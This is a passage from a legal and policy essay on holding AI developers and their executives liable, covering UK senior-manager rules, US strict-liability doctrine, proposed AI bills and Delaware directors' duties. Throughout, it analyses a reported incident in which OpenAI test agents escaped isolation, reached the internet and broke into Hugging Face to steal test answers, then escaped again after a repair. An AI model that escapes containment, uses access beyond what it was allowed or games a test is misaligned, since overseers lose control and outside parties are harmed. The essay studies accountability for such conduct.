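The duty of responsibility applies only if the firm has committed a breach, so an AI version would first need rules for AI companies. The PRA could fine Abarca because banks have detailed rules on outsourcing. AI laboratories have few comparable rules, and California's SB 53 mostly holds large developers to frameworks they write themselves. The most important rules would cover isolating dangerous tests, protecting model weights, testing before release, and telling the regulator when a model escapes its limits.

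A company could then divide the responsibilities roughly as follows.

| Role | What the person would be responsible for |
|---|---|
| Chief executive | The safety budget, and anything that nobody else on the list is in charge of |
| Head of model testing | Experiments on unreleased models, including keeping them isolated |
| Head of security | The company's network and model weights, and stopping a system that escapes |
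| Head of release | The decision to release a model and the evidence behind it |
| Chair of the board's safety committee | Whether serious warnings reach the board |

Each manager would need the power to stop the work she is responsible for. If only the chief executive can halt a test, he should be responsible for it, whatever the job titles suggest. The list must also cover unreleased models, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. The company should send the regulator its responsibilities map whenever the map changes, even though British regulators plan to stop asking banks for this. Otherwise, the company could easily redraw the map after an accident.

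Reasonable steps are harder to define than in banking. The PRA concluded that Abarca's conduct fell outside the range of reasonable responses for someone in his job, and it could draw on the experience of many other banks that had changed their computer systems. Only a handful of companies train frontier models. If all of them test carelessly, a manager could truthfully say that she did what everybody else does. The regulator would therefore have to set a minimum. For the head of testing, it might require her to:

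1. know which safeguards her staff have switched off, and why;
2. have someone outside the testing team try to break the isolation before a run starts;
3. decide in advance which events will stop the run, and give the staff on duty the power to stop it;
4. make sure that she hears about any escape within a day;
5. keep the run stopped until her staff can explain the escape and an outsider has checked the repair.

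If a manager does all this and an accident still happens, she should not be liable unless she knew of a danger that the list had missed. Following the list shouldn't be a complete defence, because knowledge of AI risks changes too quickly for a regulator to keep the list up to date.

A regulator would have to approve these managers. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models and has much of the expertise, but it can't license companies or approve their managers. Ofcom has the legal powers but less technical knowledge. A new regulator, or a new branch of an existing one, could interview every candidate, since the whole industry might have fewer than a hundred. It would have to avoid approving everyone just because there are few alternatives.

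A regime for AI executives would also need to be in the right country, and most of the leading companies are in the United States. A British regime could reach their head offices only by making approval a condition of doing business in Britain. The companies might agree, or they might leave, as the peers feared bankers would. A Californian or US federal regime would be much harder to avoid.

### The Hugging Face tests again

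If California had set up this system before May 2026, OpenAI would have broken the isolation rule by late May, when its agents reached the internet without permission. The regulator could have acted then, at least six weeks before the break-in, if OpenAI had reported the escape or an inspector had found it.

Ignorance of the warning signs would protect OpenAI's leaders from a hacking charge, and probably from a perjury charge. But under the duty of responsibility, the regulator could ask why the head of testing had not heard about an escape from her own test. If she had never told her staff to report escapes to her, her ignorance would be the main evidence against her. She would have a good defence if she had told them clearly and checked that they were doing it, but one team had still failed to report an escape.

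On 27 June the staff on duty advised letting the test continue. Under the draft rules, the agents' movement through OpenAI's network would have been one of the events that stop a run automatically. The question would again be whether the head of testing had set such a limit. The staff who gave the advice would not be senior managers.

The restart on 7 July would be the most serious problem. If the head of testing let the tests resume because the engineers said they had repaired the breached service, and didn't ask how the agents had been getting out, she would be in much the same position as Abarca. If she had demanded an explanation and had an outsider test the repair, she would probably have done enough, even though the agents broke out again four days later. OpenAI didn't say in its public account who approved the restart or what that person asked, so the regulator would also need a power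 like Ofcom's to demand information, with a named manager criminally liable for false answers.

The heads of testing and security might still blame each other, because the escape went through the company's internal network. Before the test starts, the map should settle which of them is in charge. If it gave both of them the same responsibility, the regulator would again face the problem of the committee in which nobody is to blame.

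The duty would put pressure on these managers only if the penalty mattered to them. In the worked example, releasing the model immediately is worth $100m to the executive. A fine of 15% of his annual pay would outweigh that only if he earned more than about $667m a year and the regulator caught every breach. The PRA's penalty policy also lets it take back any profit from a breach, which could in principle recover the $120m he saved by not delaying. But if the regulator detected only one breach in five, his expected loss from this would be $24m.

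A ban might deter the executive more than the fine, because it would end a career that could be worth far more. A criminal penalty for disobeying an order, as in the Online Safety Act, would deter him more still. If the regulator ordered the company to finish the safety work before release, he could not release the model secretly, so a breach would almost certainly be detected. The penalty would then only have to be as bad for him as losing $100m, and a real prospect of two years in prison might be enough. The regulator would still have to know, before the release, that the model needed more work.

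## Criminal liability without proof of knowledge

British regulators have to show that a senior manager failed to take reasonable steps before they can punish her. American food and drug law can require less. Under its responsible corporate officer doctrine, a court can convict an executive whose company ships contaminated food if he had the power to prevent it, even if he knew nothing about it. An AI executive is safe from a hacking charge if his staff never tell him what their agents are doing, but not knowing would be no defense under this doctrine.

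### Mislabelled drugs and a warehouse with rats

Joseph Dotterweich ran Buffalo Pharmacal, a small company that bought drugs from manufacturers and sold them under its own label. Some of its shipments were adulterated or mislabelled, which is a misdemeanour under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938. The jury convicted Dotterweich without evidence that he knew about the shipments, but could not agree on a verdict for the company.

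In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld Dotterweich's conviction by five votes to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned that someone has to bear the risk of bad drugs, and that executives at least have a chance to find out what their company is shipping, while its customers are helpless. He wrote that Congress had therefore put the burden on "a person otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger". He declined to define that relation and left it to prosecutors, judges and juries.

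*United States v. Park* (1975) set out a fuller test for this kind of liability. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. In 1970, Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspectors found rodents in its Philadelphia warehouse and wrote to him about it. In late 1971 they found rodents in the Baltimore warehouse, and the problem was still there the following March. Park had asked his vice-president for legal affairs, who told him that the Baltimore manager was dealing with it. He testified that he did not think he could have done anything more useful. The company pleaded guilty, a jury convicted Park on five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

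The Supreme Court upheld the conviction by six votes to three. Under its test, the prosecution must show that the executive's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that he failed to do so. Holding a senior position is not a crime in itself. Because the law does not require what is "objectively impossible", an executive can defend himself with evidence that he was powerless to prevent or correct the violation. The prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that he wasn't.

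Park's mistake was much like that of Carlos Abarca, the TSB technology chief who passed on a supplier's assurances without checking them. The PRA, however, had to show that Abarca's checks fell short of what was reasonable. In *Park*, the three dissenters complained that the trial judge had never clearly told the jury to look for negligence. The ruling left unclear whether an executive who had taken every reasonable precaution could still be guilty.

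### Three months for the egg producers

That uncertainty mattered little while the usual penalty was a small fine, but it mattered more when Austin "Jack" DeCoster and his son Peter faced prison. DeCoster owned Quality Egg in Iowa, and Peter was its chief operating officer. In 2010 the company's eggs caused a salmonella outbreak that may have made about 56,000 people ill. Both men pleaded guilty to the misdemeanour as responsible officers. Prosecutors accepted that neither had known the eggs were contaminated. The judge fined each man $100,000 and sentenced him to three months in prison, when the maximum was a year.

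On appeal, the DeCosters argued that the Constitution's due process guarantee forbids imprisoning someone for a crime that requires no guilty mind. In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected this argument two to one. Judge Diana Murphy wrote that the law punished them for their own failure to prevent the outbreak, not for what their employees did. She also considered their three-month sentences short and the maximum sentence light enough to fit earlier rulings on crimes that require no guilty mind.

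However, tests had repeatedly found salmonella in the company's barns, and the DeCosters had not done enough about it. Murphy described them as negligent. Judge Raymond Gruender joined her only because he read *Park* as requiring negligence and the sentencing judge had found enough evidence of it. Judge Clarence Beam dissented because he saw no proof of a guilty mind that could justify prison. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017. *DeCoster* therefore supports prison for a negligent executive who did not know of the violation, but it leaves doubt about whether an executive who was not negligent could be imprisoned.

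Prosecutors rarely use the doctrine against senior people at large companies. In 2007 three executives of Purdue Frederick, which sold the painkiller OxyContin, pleaded guilty over marketing that understated the risk of addiction. They got probation and together paid $34.5m. In 2011 four executives of Synthes, a medical device company, went to prison for five to nine months after the company tested a bone cement on patients without authorisation. Under guidance the FDA issued that year, its staff should consider whether a violation was obvious, whether it harmed the public and whether anyone had ignored earlier warnings. So in practice prosecutors mostly pick cases with some sign of fault.

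It is hard to tell whether this kind of liability makes companies safer. The threat of prosecution reaches far more executives than prosecutors ever charge, so it might have improved many warehouses without court records showing it. The Purdue case is discouraging, though. In 2020 Purdue Pharma, an affiliate of the company in that case, pleaded guilty to felonies over its conduct from 2007 to 2017, the decade after the three executives' convictions. By then it was bankrupt and could pay only a fraction of the penalties.

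### The mine owner who read the reports

Proving what an executive knew can be difficult even when he received the warnings. In April 2010 an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Federal inspectors had found 549 violations there in 2009, and Don Blankenship, the chief executive of the mine's owner, Massey Energy, received daily reports on violations. Prosecutors even had recordings he had made of his own phone calls.

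They charged him with conspiring to break mine safety rules wilfully, and with lying to regulators and investors about safety. The jury deliberated for about two weeks and twice reported that it could not agree. In December 2015 it convicted him of the conspiracy and acquitted him of the other charges. He got a year in prison and a $250,000 fine, the most the law allowed. The Fourth Circuit upheld the conviction in 2017, holding that reckless disregard of the safety rules was enough to make a violation wilful.

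Blankenship's crime was conspiring to break rules such as those on ventilation and coal dust. The prosecution did not have to prove that he caused the explosion, and the jury could have convicted him even if nobody had died. In theory, the authorities could have charged him before the explosion, but they began investigating him afterwards. The maximum sentence was one year, the same as the DeCosters faced, although the jury had found that he broke the rules wilfully. The charges of lying to investors and regulators carried much longer sentences.

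Prosecutors probably would not have convicted Blankenship without the mine inspectors' reports, which established that his company was breaking the rules and that he had heard about it. AI companies have no equivalent inspectors checking them against a set of rules.

### Whether the doctrine fits AI

The doctrine depends first on a clear standard, since the executive is guilty because his company broke it. Food law makes it illegal to store food where it may become contaminated, and nobody had to fall ill for Park to be guilty. An inspector could see the droppings in the Baltimore warehouse. No such standard exists for an unsafe AI model, so if releasing one were a crime, a jury would have to settle a scientific dispute. Some narrower rules might work, because an inspector could establish whether a company had run a hacking test with a route to the internet, or released a model before finishing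 a required test.

Named executives probably have the power to prevent breaches of rules like these. The largest AI companies employ far fewer people than Acme did, and a chief executive can personally cancel a test or postpone a release, whereas Park could not personally catch rats. It is less clear that an executive who lets a test go ahead can guarantee its isolation, because the system being tested may try to escape. Courts have read the powerlessness defence narrowly. In 1976 the Ninth Circuit rejected it in a case about birds in a Hawaiian food warehouse, because the company, which was waiting for materials to build a cage around the food, could have acted sooner. By the same reasoning, an AI executive could always have prevented an escape by not running the test. Strict liability would then burden dangerous testing in general, including tests that make models safer.

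The case for criminal liability without fault is weakest when penalties are severe. As Slabe notes, the Supreme Court has mostly confined strict criminal liability to regulatory crimes with modest penalties. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), which concerned a gun law with a ten-year maximum sentence, the Court required proof that the owner knew his rifle could fire automatically. An AI offence modelled on *Park* would probably need a maximum sentence of no more than about a year.

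The executive in the worked example gains $100m by releasing immediately. If the law required the safety work and regulators caught every breach, a likely prison term of a few months, along with a criminal record and the loss of his job, might be enough to stop him. If they caught only one breach in five, those penalties probably would not be enough. Longer sentences would require prosecutors to prove more, and both of the main bills in Congress that threaten AI executives with prison require that additional proof.

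### Twenty years for building superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it defines superintelligence as a system that outperforms people at most cognitive tasks, or one that could work out how to destroy or disempower humanity and then do it. Until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had all its staff and had set clear rules, companies would also have to pause work on any system trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. After that, companies would need a charter to build or sell such systems.

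The sponsors described the penalties broadly. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary Sanders and Casar released before the bill itself, proposed up to 20 years in prison for any person who attempts to "violate or circumvent" the pause or the ban, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The press release for the bill's introduction, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, kept this wording.

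The bill itself is apparently narrower. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, the prison terms would apply to "certain company decisionmakers" and to individuals outside companies, and only for reckless violations. Companies could lose their authorisation to operate, and the government could seize assets and intellectual property connected with a violation. An engineer who followed instructions therefore seems to fall outside the criminal provisions, though that depends on how a court reads "decisionmakers".

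Recklessness is much harder to prove than liability under *Park*. A prosecutor would probably have to show that the executive saw a serious risk that his company was building a forbidden system and went ahead anyway. For the ban on superintelligence, the best evidence might be the executive's own speeches. Someone who has told investors that his next model may outperform people at most things would struggle to deny seeing the risk. A cautious executive would stop making such predictions, and the public would lose some useful warnings.

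The definition still leaves much open to dispute, because a company may not know whether a model beats people in most domains until after training. The sponsors' first summary was broader, covering systems that could match people across "a broad range" of tasks. The pause is more like the food law in that it sets a line a company can check before training, since the company plans how much computing to buy.

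The sponsors compare their 20-year maximum to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is as dangerous as they believe, but federal nuclear weapons offences generally require knowing or wilful conduct, which is harder to prove than recklessness. The comparison also fits the pause less well, because a company that trained a model just over the limit would be breaking a rule about timing, even if the model was harmless.

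In the worked example, the bill would very probably stop the immediate release, since 20 years in prison is a lot to risk for $100m. But a pause could last longer than the safety work needs. If the department took twice as long to set up and the extra time made the model no safer, the delay would cost $12bn, more than the $10bn of expected harm it would prevent.

The bill is still in committee, and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Several current employees of AI companies support it, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind.

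### Prison for disobeying an emergency order

The bipartisan FRONTIER Act would impose criminal penalties on executives who defy the government. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, presents the bill mainly as national rules on transparency and audits. The criminal penalties are in section 8, which lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The term means a present or impending risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1bn in property damage.

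The Secretary could first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, then replace it with a renewable 90-day final order. Each order would have to name the model, describe the danger, set a timetable for compliance and state what would end the restrictions. Normally the company would get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger were too urgent.

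Under the bill text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, a "person" who "willfully violates, or willfully directs, induces, or procures a violation of" an emergency order faces a fine of up to $1m, up to ten years in prison, or both. The bill does not define "person", but federal statutes normally use the word for individuals as well as companies, and only an individual can go to prison. The wording on directing a violation would plainly cover a chief executive who told staff to ignore an order, but would less clearly cover one who failed to notice that they were ignoring it.

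Individuals could also face civil penalties. An order would bind the company and anyone who knew about the order and acted with the company in the restricted work. Anyone bound by an order could be fined up to $10m for each day they violated it, without proof of wilfulness. At the maximum fine, a single breach lasting a year would cost the company in the worked example $3.65bn, less than the $5bn it gains by releasing now. If the executive were personally fined at the same rate, he would lose his $100m gain in ten days.

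Orders under the FRONTIER Act, like those under Britain's Online Safety Act, would tell the executive exactly what he must not do. The FRONTIER Act would go further and bar a defendant from disputing a final order's validity at an enforcement trial. A company that thought the Secretary was wrong would have to sue separately in the federal district court in Washington, where a judge could set the order aside. The jury in the criminal case would therefore hear mainly about whether the defendant knew of the order and deliberately disobeyed it, and little about whether the model was dangerous.

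That makes the offence easier to prove and gives some protection to honest executives, who can avoid prison by obeying the order while the company challenges it. The protection is weaker under a provisional order, because courts could hear only constitutional challenges until a final order replaced it. The Supreme Court accepted a similar restriction on challenges to wartime price controls in *Yakus v. United States* (1944), so this one may be lawful, though some people would find it hard to accept when the penalty is ten years in prison.

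The main weakness is that no crime exists until the Secretary acts. Section 8 would also be the only way for federal officials, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If the Secretary didn't know about the danger, or preferred not to interfere, executives would face no criminal risk under the section. In the worked example, the Secretary would have to learn of a 2% chance of disaster before the release and conclude that it was imminent.

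### Punishing the company for failing to prevent harm

Slabe thinks the law should judge organisations, because decisions in a large company rarely depend on what one person was thinking. His model is the UK offence of failing to prevent fraud, created by section 199 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. If someone associated with a large organisation commits fraud intending to benefit it, the organisation is guilty unless it proves it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud.

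For AI, he would require the prosecution to prove:

1. that an AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute;
2. that the defendant developed and deployed the system, which includes using it internally.

The prosecution would not have to prove that the system or any person knew or intended anything. The company would escape conviction if it proved it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent the harm. Slabe describes this as a negligence offence and puts the burden of proving care on the company because it holds the evidence.

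Britain dropped a similar reversal of the burden of proof for individual bankers in 2015 but has kept it for companies, where it is easier to defend because a company cannot go to prison. Slabe also cites *Dotterweich* and *Park* as signs that American law already accepts the separation of act from fault. The parallel is fairly good, although under *Park* executives need only raise the defence that they were powerless to prevent the violation, and the prosecution must then disprove it. His other American example, TD Bank's 2024 guilty plea to failing to maintain an adequate programme against money laundering, is weaker because that offence requires a wilful failure.

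Slabe argues that it is worth prosecuting a company even though it has "no soul to damn and no body to kick", in the old phrase he adapts. He says a conviction costs shareholders money and harms officers' careers and reputations. It also condemns the company publicly, which an award of damages does not, and lets a court withdraw a model or put the company on probation under a supervised safety programme. He would keep the defence for a lab that can prove it was careful, because convicting such a lab would weaken the condemnation and might deter valuable work.

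Slabe admits that such offences rarely produce convictions, and he expects the benefit to come from changes in industry practice. A corporate conviction can also achieve little, as an early British case shows. In 2018 a London jury convicted Skansen Interiors, a small refurbishment company, of failing to prevent bribery. The company was dormant and had no assets, so the judge imposed no penalty. Its former managing director went to prison for the bribery itself.

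The worked example has the same problem on a larger scale, because after the catastrophe victims would already have claims on everything the company owned, so a criminal fine would add nothing. A fine for a smaller accident could hurt the company, and putting it on probation might then prevent a larger one. A legislature could also make senior officers guilty if the company's offence resulted from their neglect. Slabe does not propose this for AI, but he led the introduction of Australian workplace manslaughter offences that exposed officers to up to 25 years in prison for negligence.

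Mihailis Diamantis's rule would attribute an AI system's acts to the company, so Congress would not have to write a new offence for each kind of harm. If an AI system committed fraud, the ordinary law of fraud would apply. Slabe objects that prosecutors would still have to fit a machine's behaviour to the elements of a crime designed for people. Slabe's offence seems easier to use for catastrophic accidents, while Diamantis's rule works better for dishonest conduct that does little physical damage, such as an AI sales agent lying to thousands of customers.

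### What each rule would have done about Hugging Face

The responsible corporate officer doctrine would not have applied as the law stood in July 2026, because hacking requires intent and no rule like those in food law, which allow conviction without proof of intent, covered the tests. If Congress had made it a misdemeanour for a company to let a system under test get into other people's computers, prosecutors would have had a good case against whoever had the authority to stop the run. Those people might have included the staff who advised on 27 June that it could continue, since the doctrine depends on authority more than rank.

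Sam Altman had the authority too. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the message board, but that would not be a defence. Park, however, had received letters from inspectors, and the DeCosters had salmonella results from their own barns. If no warning had reached Altman, sending him to prison would raise the question that *DeCoster* left open. A prosecutor would probably argue that it was negligent to run such tests without a system for passing warnings to senior executives.

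If the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act had been in force and OpenAI's models exceeded its computing threshold, OpenAI would have violated the pause by developing them, and the break-in would have been almost irrelevant. An executive who knew the scale of training would have had little defence. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites the OpenAI agents as a reason for the bill, but a company that developed the same models and kept its tests perfectly sealed would have committed the same offence.

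Under the FRONTIER Act, criminal liability would have depended on the government learning of the escapes in May. If OpenAI had reported them, the Secretary could have barred the tests until OpenAI secured them, because section 8 covers internal use. Anyone who then knowingly approved the restart on 7 July could have gone to prison. But agents using a message board and reaching the internet would have been weak evidence of an imminent danger to more than 50 lives or $1bn of property. The Secretary would probably have waited, and without an order, nobody could have been prosecuted for breaking one.

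Diamantis's rule would give prosecutors a plausible charge against OpenAI. The company controlled the agents, and about 700 of them took part in the break-in. One had reasoned that their access was probably unauthorised, which is likely the closest software can come to having a guilty mind. OpenAI could reply that it did not benefit, because stealing the answers to a test invalidates the results. The court would have to decide whether the benefit of running the agents was enough, or whether the break-in itself had to help the company.

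Slabe's offence fits best, if the threshold is low enough. The losses at Hugging Face would fall far short of the $1bn threshold in several bills, so the statute would need a lower figure or need to count intrusions into other companies' systems as serious harm. The prosecution would have little difficulty with the rest of its case, since OpenAI had developed the models and was using them internally. OpenAI would then have to prove that it was reasonable to test hacking ability with safeguards off and to resume on 7 July. It might point out that Anthropic and Meta have disclosed similar intrusions, but a court could decide that the whole industry had been careless.

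If OpenAI lost, its shareholders would pay the fine, and they might reasonably ask why the board had let the tests run without hearing about the escapes.

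## Directors' duties

Directors owe their duties to the company and, through it, to its shareholders. Shareholders who think a board ignored a danger can sue its directors, but usually on the company's behalf, so any damages go to the company. People outside the company can't enforce directors' duties, however much the company harms them.

The state where a company is incorporated sets its directors' duties, wherever its offices are. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's parent, Alphabet, are Delaware companies, so Delaware law matters most here. It requires directors to make decisions on reasonable information (the duty of care) and to act honestly in the company's interest (the duty of loyalty).

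### A profitable risk to other people

In the worked example, releasing the model now is worth $5bn to shareholders and imposes $9bn of extra expected harm on outsiders. Unless the law required a delay, a board that votes for immediate release has served its shareholders and breached no duty.

A board that votes to wait would probably be safe from liability too. Under the business judgment rule, Delaware courts don't overturn decisions that directors make honestly, on reasonable information and without a personal stake. The directors could say that a catastrophe would ruin the company's reputation, and a judge would not re-examine that judgment. The rule lets directors be cautious but does not stop them from being reckless.

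James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, argued that the company's directors had a duty to consider the damage Meta does to the rest of the economy, because most of its shareholders also own shares in many other companies. In 2024 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster of the Court of Chancery, which hears Delaware's company cases, dismissed the claim. He held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that one company. A pension fund that owns shares in an AI company and in the many other companies a catastrophe would damage may well lose from an early release, but the AI company's directors can ignore the fund's other investments.

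### The duty to find out

Delaware directors must try to learn whether their company is breaking the law. The rule comes from a case about Caremark, a healthcare company that paid about $250m after its employees made illegal payments to doctors. In 1996 Chancellor William Allen approved a settlement of the shareholders' suit and wrote that a board must make a good-faith effort to ensure that the company has a system for reporting such problems to the board. He added that a claim that directors had breached this duty was possibly the hardest in company law to win.

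The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's approach in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50m because its employees failed to report suspicious transactions. Its directors won, since they had set up a compliance programme and received regular reports about it. The court held that failing in oversight is a breach of loyalty and requires bad faith. A shareholder has to prove one of two things:

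1. the directors completely failed to set up any system of reporting or controls;
2. they had a system but consciously failed to monitor it, and so kept themselves from learning about problems that needed their attention.

Carelessness isn't enough. A director who honestly tries to oversee the company and does it badly is not liable.

For years hardly any of these suits got past the first hearing. Then in 2015, ice cream from the Texas company Blue Bell infected customers with listeria, and three died. Inspectors had been finding dripping pipes and dirty equipment at its plants since 2009, and in 2014 the company had ten positive tests for listeria. A shareholder obtained the board's minutes, which recorded no discussion of listeria until after the first recall. Managers had told the directors only good news, including that an audit "went well".

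The trial judge dismissed the suit, and the Supreme Court reversed him. Chief Justice Leo Strine (2019), in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, noted that the board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss food safety and no rule requiring managers to report on it. The directors answered that the company had safety manuals and government inspections. Strine replied that these showed what managers did, but the board still had to make its own effort to oversee a risk he called "mission critical". Because the case was at an early stage, he took the shareholder's allegations as true, and the ruling let the suit continue without finding anyone liable.

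Shareholders also normally have to ask the board to sue, unless they can show that at least half of it couldn't decide impartially. Blue Bell's directors had 15 votes between them, so the shareholder needed to cast doubt on eight, and the trial judge had accepted only seven. The eighth vote belonged to a retired finance chief who owed his career to the chief executive's family. The family had also led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a college building after him, and the Supreme Court thought he might find it hard to sue them. Directors chosen by an AI company's founders could have the same difficulty suing those founders.

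Lawyers disagree about how much *Marchand* changed. Jones Day's *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects* (2019) says it was not a "sea change", while the law professor Martin Petrin (2026), in *AI Accountability from the Outside In*, sees signs of tightening. The test has not changed, but judges have since been more willing to apply it when a company depends on one dangerous product. In that respect, a company that sells little except AI models looks more like Blue Bell than a conglomerate.

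### Boeing's board and McDonald's head of personnel

The next major test came after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let a shareholders' suit against Boeing's directors proceed. According to the complaint, no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, the board had no regular schedule for discussing it, and after the first crash the directors treated the matter largely as a publicity problem. Federal certification of the aircraft did not excuse the board.

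The directors settled for $237.5m, which their insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience and to create an ombudsman for employees' concerns. The money went to Boeing, not to the passengers' families, who had to bring their own claims.

In the McDonald's case of 2023, Vice Chancellor Laster held that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. Shareholders alleged that David Fairhurst, the head of human resources, had ignored signs of widespread sexual harassment and had harassed colleagues himself. Laster ruled that an officer must gather information about his own area, which for a chief executive is the whole company, and report serious warnings upward. The claims eventually failed, partly because the directors had responded to the warnings.

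This duty is the closest American equivalent to the British senior manager's duty. It could apply to the head of model testing at an AI company who learns that agents have escaped and deliberately tells nobody. But a plaintiff would have to prove bad faith, so Carlos Abarca, the TSB technology chief who trusted a supplier too readily, would almost certainly not have been liable.

### When breaking the law pays

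Directors of Delaware companies may not knowingly break the law, even to make shareholders richer. In a 2011 suit over Massey Energy, which owned the Upper Big Branch mine, Strine wrote that "Delaware law does not charter law breakers." A board that decides to ignore a safety rule because the fines cost less than compliance is disloyal to the company.

This rule applies however small the fine. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is $1m, which is trivial beside the $6bn that the company in the example saves by releasing now. But SB 53 also obliges the company to follow its own safety framework. If that framework required the extra months of work and the directors knowingly approved the release anyway, they would have breached their duty of loyalty. Directors' duties can therefore strengthen a weak safety statute.

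The duty of oversight adds very little where there is no statute. In 2020 hackers hid malicious code in software made by SolarWinds and used it to get into government departments and large companies. Shareholders sued the directors for neglecting cybersecurity, which was vital to a software company. Vice Chancellor Sam Glasscock dismissed the case in 2022. He thought poorly of the board's oversight, but the shareholders had not shown that the directors let the company break any law or otherwise acted in bad faith. Citigroup's directors won a similar case in 2009, after the bank lost billions on subprime mortgages, because courts leave business risks to the board's judgment.

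Under these cases, directors do not breach their duty merely by harming outsiders, and the law normally protects them if a risky decision loses the company money. Illegal conduct can still be a breach, so the duty restrains a catastrophically dangerous release mainly where legislators have already required safety by law. The table applies this to the worked example.

| What the law requires | What the directors do | Are they in breach? |
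|---|---|---|
| No particular safety work | Release now to save $6bn | No |
| The extra safety work | Release now, knowing the work is unfinished | Yes |
| The extra safety work | Release now, having never set up any way to learn whether staff follow safety law | Probably |
| The extra safety work | Release now, after an honest but mistaken report that the work is finished | No |

Because companies write their own frameworks under SB 53, directors who approve a vague one give themselves fewer legal obligations to oversee.

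### Charter clauses and friendlier states

Directors rarely pay damages for carelessness, partly because their companies have excused it in advance. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court held directors personally liable for approving the sale of their company after a two-hour meeting. The legislature responded the next year by allowing exculpation clauses, which are charter provisions that free directors from paying damages for breaching the duty of care. These clauses can't cover disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of law or improper personal gains.

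Most large companies have adopted charter clauses that protect directors from paying shareholders damages for carelessness. Since 2022 the clauses can also protect senior officers, but only when shareholders sue for their own losses. That excludes oversight suits, which seek to recover the company's losses. Because of these clauses, oversight cases against directors depend on proving bad faith. If a board releases a dangerous model after a sloppy discussion, shareholders can seldom collect damages from the directors unless they can show something worse than sloppiness. The charter doesn't bind outsiders, so someone injured by a director's own wrongdoing can still sue the director.

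Delaware made these suits harder in March 2025 by limiting the documents that a shareholder can demand before suing. Shareholders can now usually get only formal records, such as the board's minutes and the papers it received, mostly from the previous three years. These records could still show that a board never discussed safety, as they did at Blue Bell. Emails and chat messages are much harder to get, and at an AI company they might be the only record of a warning that staff sent and managers didn't pass on.

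Companies can also leave Delaware. Tesla moved its incorporation to Texas in 2024, after a Delaware judge struck down Elon Musk's pay package, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced a move to Nevada the following year. Under Nevada's default rule, directors and officers pay damages only for intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. A board that knew of no violation because it had set up no reporting system might therefore be liable in Delaware but not in Nevada.

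Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies bar shareholders who own less than a set stake, of up to 3%, from suing on the company's behalf. In a company worth $600bn, 3% is $18bn of stock. Shareholders normally have to approve a move to Texas, but they have little reason to object if they profit from the risks the company takes. Safety laws are harder to escape by moving, since California can apply SB 53 to a developer wherever it is incorporated.

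### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and so is OpenAI's main business. This is a type of for-profit company whose charter names a benefit to society. Anthropic's is the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Delaware law requires the directors of such a company to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the benefit named in the charter.

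In the worked example, this board would have to consider the $9bn of expected harm to outsiders as well as the $5bn gain to shareholders. The statute doesn't set a weight for either. Directors satisfy it if they are informed and have no conflict of interest, and if a person of sound judgment could have approved their decision. This standard would protect a board that chose to wait, but it might also protect one that released the model, perhaps on the ground that the model would speed up medical research.

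The public can't sue over how directors strike the balance, because under the statute directors owe no duty to the people affected. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company, or $2m of its shares if that is less and the company is listed, can enforce the balancing rule. Unless the charter provides otherwise, a failure to balance by disinterested directors isn't bad faith, so an exculpation clause can rule out damages and leave shareholders able to seek only a court order. No Delaware court appears to have held directors liable for getting the balance wrong. Shareholders are also an odd choice of enforcer, because in the example they gain from the release.

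A company can also give up its benefit corporation status. In Delaware, a majority of shareholders' votes is enough. Musk's xAI, which began as a Nevada benefit corporation, dropped the status by 2024.

OpenAI has a stricter arrangement. When it reorganised in October 2025, a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the business, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated conditions. On questions of safety and security, the directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of making AI benefit humanity, not shareholders' profits. They could therefore take the $6bn cost of waiting into account only if it harmed the mission, though they could still argue that falling behind a less careful rival would do so. State officials also have a power that the public lacks, because they supervise charities.

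At Anthropic, a trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can appoint a majority of the board, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change this arrangement. The directors the trust appoints owe the same duties as the other directors.

### A safety committee on every board

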